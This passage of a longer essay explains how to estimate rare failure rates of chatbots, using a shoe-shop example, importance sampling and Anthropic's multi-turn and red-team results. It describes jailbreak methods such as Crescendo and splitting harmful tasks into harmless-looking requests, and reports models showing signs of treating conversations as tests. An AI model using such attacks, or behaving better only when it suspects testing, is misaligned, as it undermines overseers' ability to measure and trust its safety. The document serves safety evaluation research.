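In the shoe shop, 50 of 100,000 customers ask for a code, or 0.05%, and five of them get one. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 test conversations and makes half of them requests for a code, worded as real customers word them. The weight for each request is 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001. If 50 of the 500 requests succeed and no other conversation leaks a code, the raw failure rate is 5%. The corrected rate is

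50 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00005

or 0.005%, which is the true rate. If the shop had instead taken 1,000 real conversations at random, it would have had a 95% chance of finding no leak.

The shop can do this because it knows how often customers ask for codes and can copy the way they ask. An adaptive attacker writes conversations of its own, so each conversation needs its own weight. The probabilities of the assistant's replies are the same in P and Q and cancel out. For a conversation of k turns, this leaves

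P/Q = (c1 / a1) × (c2 / a2) × … × (ck / ak)

where c1 is the probability that a customer would write the first message, a1 is the probability that the attacker would, and so on for each later message, given the conversation so far.

A tester could only estimate the customer probabilities, for example with a language model trained on real chats, and the errors multiply across turns. If the estimate is double the true probability at every turn, the weight of a ten-turn conversation is about 1,000 times too high.

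The attacker's own probabilities are also hard to calculate. A tester can get the probability of each message from the language model that writes it, but Crescendo deletes the messages that the target model refuses, and X-Teaming rewrites messages that lower its score. To calculate Q for the remaining conversation, the tester would have to account for everything the program might have tried and discarded.

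Even if every probability is known, the attacker might almost never produce the conversations that matter. Most of the shop's losses come from clumsy requests that sometimes work. An attacker trained to use a few sophisticated tricks will hardly ever make one, so a test of realistic size would probably contain none, and the corrected rate would be too low.

Sampling can miss rare outputs even in much simpler settings. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how often inputs drawn from a known distribution make a small model choose one particular next token. Importance sampling over the inputs often finds none that trigger the rarest tokens, and then estimates their probability as zero. The paper's alternative searches the model's internal activity instead of its inputs. It applies to a set of inputs, but only to a single token of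 output.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Another approach is to test a small random sample of prompts and extrapolate to a much larger number. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from each prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually look safe when tested once.

The method uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample. It converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extending the line predicts the highest probability among a larger number of prompts. Because the line is straight, the predicted −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

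Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, p will be about 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could compare the forecasts with the real maximum. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation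 than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

The forecast covers a set of single prompts and assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. It can therefore predict what happens when an attacker sends 100 times as many prompts of the same kind, but not what happens when the prompts come from customers instead. The experiments also excluded attackers that adapt to the model's replies.

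### Estimating very rare replies

Several methods from 2026 estimate the rates of failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Some keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad reply. Importance sampling works much better with a fixed prompt, because a language model can compute the probability of any reply it might write.

Iterative Unalignment, by Yang and colleagues, makes a copy of the model and retrains it to produce the rare reply more often. The researchers sample from the copy, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting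 the retraining.

If the copy learns only one of the ways the original produces the event, the estimate misses the others, as it would with an attacker that relies on a few tricks. Yang and colleagues monitor the weights for signs of this and adjust the training. They used small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the probability of such rare events requires an enormous number of samples.

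*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also covers one fixed prompt, but its method takes all its samples from the original model, without retraining. The method starts many replies at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies the partial replies that seem to be heading for the rare event and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group of replies keeps the same total weight.

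Suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. It reduces the other 98 to 50 replies that share the remaining 0.98. If five of the dangerous copies end in a failure and no other reply does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the replies, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

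Crescendo also discards failed attempts and continues from successful ones, but it keeps no weights, so we can't tell from its success rate how likely the successful conversation was to begin with.

RARETRAP (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*) covers a set of prompts instead of one. The researchers needed every prompt in the set to have a definite probability, so they built an artificial set. Their program draws random numbers and uses a second language model to convert them into a string of tokens. It then narrows the search in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the most extreme replies and generating similar ones.

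If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the prompts, and half of those left after three stages produce the target behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05%. The method needs only the target model's replies, so the researchers could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. On the two closed models, they measured only how often replies became extremely long, a fault that wastes computing power. The estimates changed considerably with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

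None of these estimators covers a whole conversation in which the user responds to the model. In principle, a tester could extend Weighted Ensemble to do so. A simulated customer would write the messages, and the tester would copy the conversations that seem to be heading for a failure. This would estimate the failure rate among simulated customers. To apply that estimate to the shop, the tester would still need real conversations to check that simulated customers ask for codes as often, and in the same ways, as real customers do.

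## What do developers' own multi-turn tests report?

Some developers already test new models with simulated users, though these are mostly designed to provoke failures rather than to act like typical users. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 system cards include failure rates for several kinds of conversation.

### Anthropic's simulated users

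Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, describes multi-turn tests with simulated users. The company's policy experts specify each user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages. A conversation passes only if every reply from the tested model is appropriate. Anthropic grades each conversation by a rubric for its subject and warns against comparing scores between subjects. Its account of these tests does not name the judge or give the judge's error rates.

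Anthropic used the same method for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The table shows the share of conversations that passed in two subjects, as reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic tested each model both without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and with the system prompt of Claude.ai, its consumer chat service. It switched off the live product's additional safeguards.

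| Model | Child safety, no system prompt | Child safety, Claude.ai prompt | Self-harm, no system prompt | Self-harm, Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 84% ± 6 | 100% | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 |
| Opus 5 | 86% ± 4 | 99% ± 2 | 69% ± 9 | 90% ± 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 | 63% ± 10 | 90% ± 6 |
| Fable 5 | 88% ± 5 | 98% ± 2 | 58% ± 14 | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 89% ± 5 | not offered | 54% ± 14 | not offered |

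The system prompt makes far more difference than the choice of model. Fable 5.1 failed in 40% of the self-harm conversations without the system prompt and in 6% with it. Neither figure would apply to the shoe shop's assistant if it were built on this model, because the shop would write its own system prompt.

The faults that Anthropic's reviewers describe are milder than encouraging self-harm. For example, the model agreed that self-harm can bring relief while still urging the user to get help. The 40% is therefore not the share of conversations in which the model encouraged self-harm. A long conversation also gives the model many chances to make such a mistake. If each of ten replies independently had a 5% chance of a fault, about 40% of conversations would fail.

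The card gives no number of conversations for these two subjects, but the margins imply one. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, then

number of conversations = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

For Fable 5.1 without the system prompt, this gives about 50 conversations on self-harm and 140 on child safety. The card reports no margin of error for Fable 5's perfect score on self-harm, but if that score also comes from about 50 conversations, the true failure rate with these simulated users could be as high as 7%.

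Anthropic does give the numbers for a new set of tests on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The set has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. In these tests, even partial help counts as harmful. Conversations in the same scenario share a persona and a plan, so the 160 conversations are not independent. At a pass rate of 50%, 160 independent conversations would give a margin of error of about 8 points. If the model always passed some scenarios and always failed the others, the margin of error for scenarios of this kind would be about 25 points.

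### Worse on single messages, level in conversation

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies to 5.3% of single harmful messages, compared with 2.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found that the two models performed about equally overall in multi-turn conversations, although Fable 5.1 did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

The multi-turn tests are too small to support that conclusion. The pass rate fell by 2.4 points (±0.8) on single messages and by 5 points (±8) on child safety conversations, and it rose by 6 points (±20) on self-harm conversations. Either multi-turn test could easily have missed a 2.4-point decline.

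Single-message and multi-turn tests also weight subjects differently. Questions about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's single-message tests. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic deliberately grades such replies strictly. Disordered eating also contributed to the gap, but Anthropic publishes no multi-turn rate for it and relies instead on experts who read the conversations.

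In other subjects, those experts also noticed faults that an overall rate can hide. Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. It also sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation, which a single-message test cannot detect. It was somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to accept an academic or historical reason for a harmful request.

Other cards from the same months report similarly mixed changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that multi-turn behaviour was in line with the previous Opus model's, and that a new set of election conversations produced fewer failed and borderline replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports better results in conversations about biological weapons but worse results in those about surveillance and influence operations. A developer who cares mainly about one of these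 subjects would learn little from being told that the model is about as safe as the last one.

### An attacker with 400 calls

The simulated users follow a specification, and each conversation counts separately. In its cyberattack tests, Anthropic also runs a more persistent attacker, a language model without safety training that plays a human red teamer. It can make up to 400 calls to the target model. When the safeguards block a request, the attacker is told and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else, much as Crescendo does.

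Each task has a goal that a program can verify, such as copying certain data out of a test system. This removes most of the doubt about the judge, since a persuasive but useless reply does not pass the check. Another model looks for attackers that passed by cheating. Unlike the simulated-user tests, this test includes the product's safeguards.

Anthropic removed two tasks and added seven for the September card, then reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with eight runs for each. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Because Anthropic reran the older models, the new tasks do not distort the comparison.

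Outside companies also tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some automatically, and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used Shade, an attacker trained on many red-teaming strategies, to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve either attack or defence. Shade obtained useful information on two questions, both dual-use.

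Shade succeeded on none of the 100 harmful questions, so the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 3.6%. That limit applies only to this attacker, questions like these and the budget Shade had, which the card does not give.

### What counts as a serious jailbreak?

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers tried to reproduce working attacks on publicly documented software vulnerabilities. They reported 11 possible breaks, which Anthropic then reviewed. The number of successes depends on the definition:

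| What counts as a success | Successes |
|---|---|
| The testers reported a possible break | 11 |
| The testers broke the task into requests that each looked acceptable, and the model answered them | 10 |
| The session ended with a working attack | 4 |
| The session ended with a working attack that used Fable 5.1 alone | 0 |

In the remaining case, the model found and repaired a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the four sessions that produced a working attack, a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

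If that is right, Fable 5.1 gave the attackers nothing they lacked, and zero is a reasonable count. But a real attacker can also use two models, so the count should be four if the test is meant to measure what attackers could accomplish with access to Fable 5.1. To decide between these readings, the testers could give the weaker model the same tasks, time and human help without access to Fable 5.1. This would be a baseline, like sending plain requests to measure how much a jailbreak adds.

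Anthropic's main claim about Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards is narrower still. It has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The term comes from a draft framework that Anthropic published when it made Fable 5 available again. The framework scores each jailbreak technique on four scales:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
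- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The total determines a level from 0 to 4, where 4 is critical and each level is several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the technique is level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic may raise the calculated level if it seems too low for the real risk, but may not lower it.

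Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak, with the same model behavior, would be at level 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

In the shop, getting a discount code that is already on the poster in the window would be at level 0. A trick that obtains any of the secret codes would score higher. Its score would rise again once someone posted it on the bargain hunters' forum, even though the assistant had not changed.

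This makes severity different from an attack success rate (ASR), which gives every goal the same weight. An attacker could succeed on 60% of goals without finding a serious jailbreak, or on only 1% and find a critical one. The framework is useful for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it does not measure how often a model fails. A model with no critical jailbreak may still have many less severe ones.

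The claim also depends on how long people searched. Suppose a critical technique exists and testers of this skill would need 200 hours on average to find it, with the same chance of success in every hour. They would have a 69% chance of missing it in 74 hours. A report of a failed search should therefore state how many hours testers spent searching.

### Which failure rate do these tests measure?

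OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which has a new model answer messages from real users, has a different purpose from these tests.

| Test | What it estimates | Attempts allowed | Judge | Is uncertainty stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulated users | Share of scripted scenarios' conversations without a bad reply | One conversation | Unnamed, with a rubric for each subject | Yes, as margins |
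| Anthropic's persistent attacker | Resistance of the model and its safeguards to repeated attack | 400 calls | A program that checks the result | Yes, as error bars |
| Gray Swan's Shade | Share of questions on which the attacker gets useful information | Not given | Not given | No |
| OpenAI's Deployment Simulation | Rate of bad replies in ordinary use | One reply | GPT-5 Thinking | Yes, as the error of past forecasts |

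Anthropic's simulated users are most useful for comparing models within one card. For example, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 passed 96% of child safety conversations with the Claude.ai prompt, compared with 85% for Sonnet 4.6. The margins of error are 2 and 4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the prompt, Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 4.6 (88% and 92%), so the improvement probably comes from the prompt or from how well Sonnet 5 follows it.

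Comparisons between cards are less reliable because Anthropic keeps revising its tests. In June, it reported that Fable 5, with the Claude.ai prompt, gave harmful replies to 1.49% of harmful single messages. In September, it reported 0.46% for the same model and attributed such differences to routine updates of the tests. A reader comparing scores across the two cards could mistake this difference for a threefold improvement in safety.

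Keeping Opus 4.6 as the simulated user makes comparisons more consistent, but Opus 4.6 may become too weak an attacker for newer models. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeed much less often once the target model is more capable than the attacker. A newer model might therefore pass more conversations without being any safer against an equally new attacker.

Evaluation awareness could also explain some of the apparent progress from one model to the next. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) examines results from a separate automated test of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November model. An automated investigator looked inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. A judge found clear signs of this in 43% of conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and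 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. For Sonnet 5, it reported only modest effects on behaviour.

The simulated-user rates can also give a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed in 40% of self-harm conversations, give or take 14 points, counting mild faults as failures. If the judge's verdicts and the margin are accurate, the worst-case rate on these scenarios is at least 26%. With the Claude.ai prompt, the model passed every child safety conversation, so the lower bound there is zero.

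None of Anthropic's tests measures how often models fail in ordinary use, because experts choose what the simulated users want. The self-harm conversations come closest, since many people who talk to a chatbot about self-harm are in distress and aren't trying to make it misbehave. To turn the 40% into an ordinary-use rate, a developer would need to know how common such conversations are and whether people in distress write like the simulated users.
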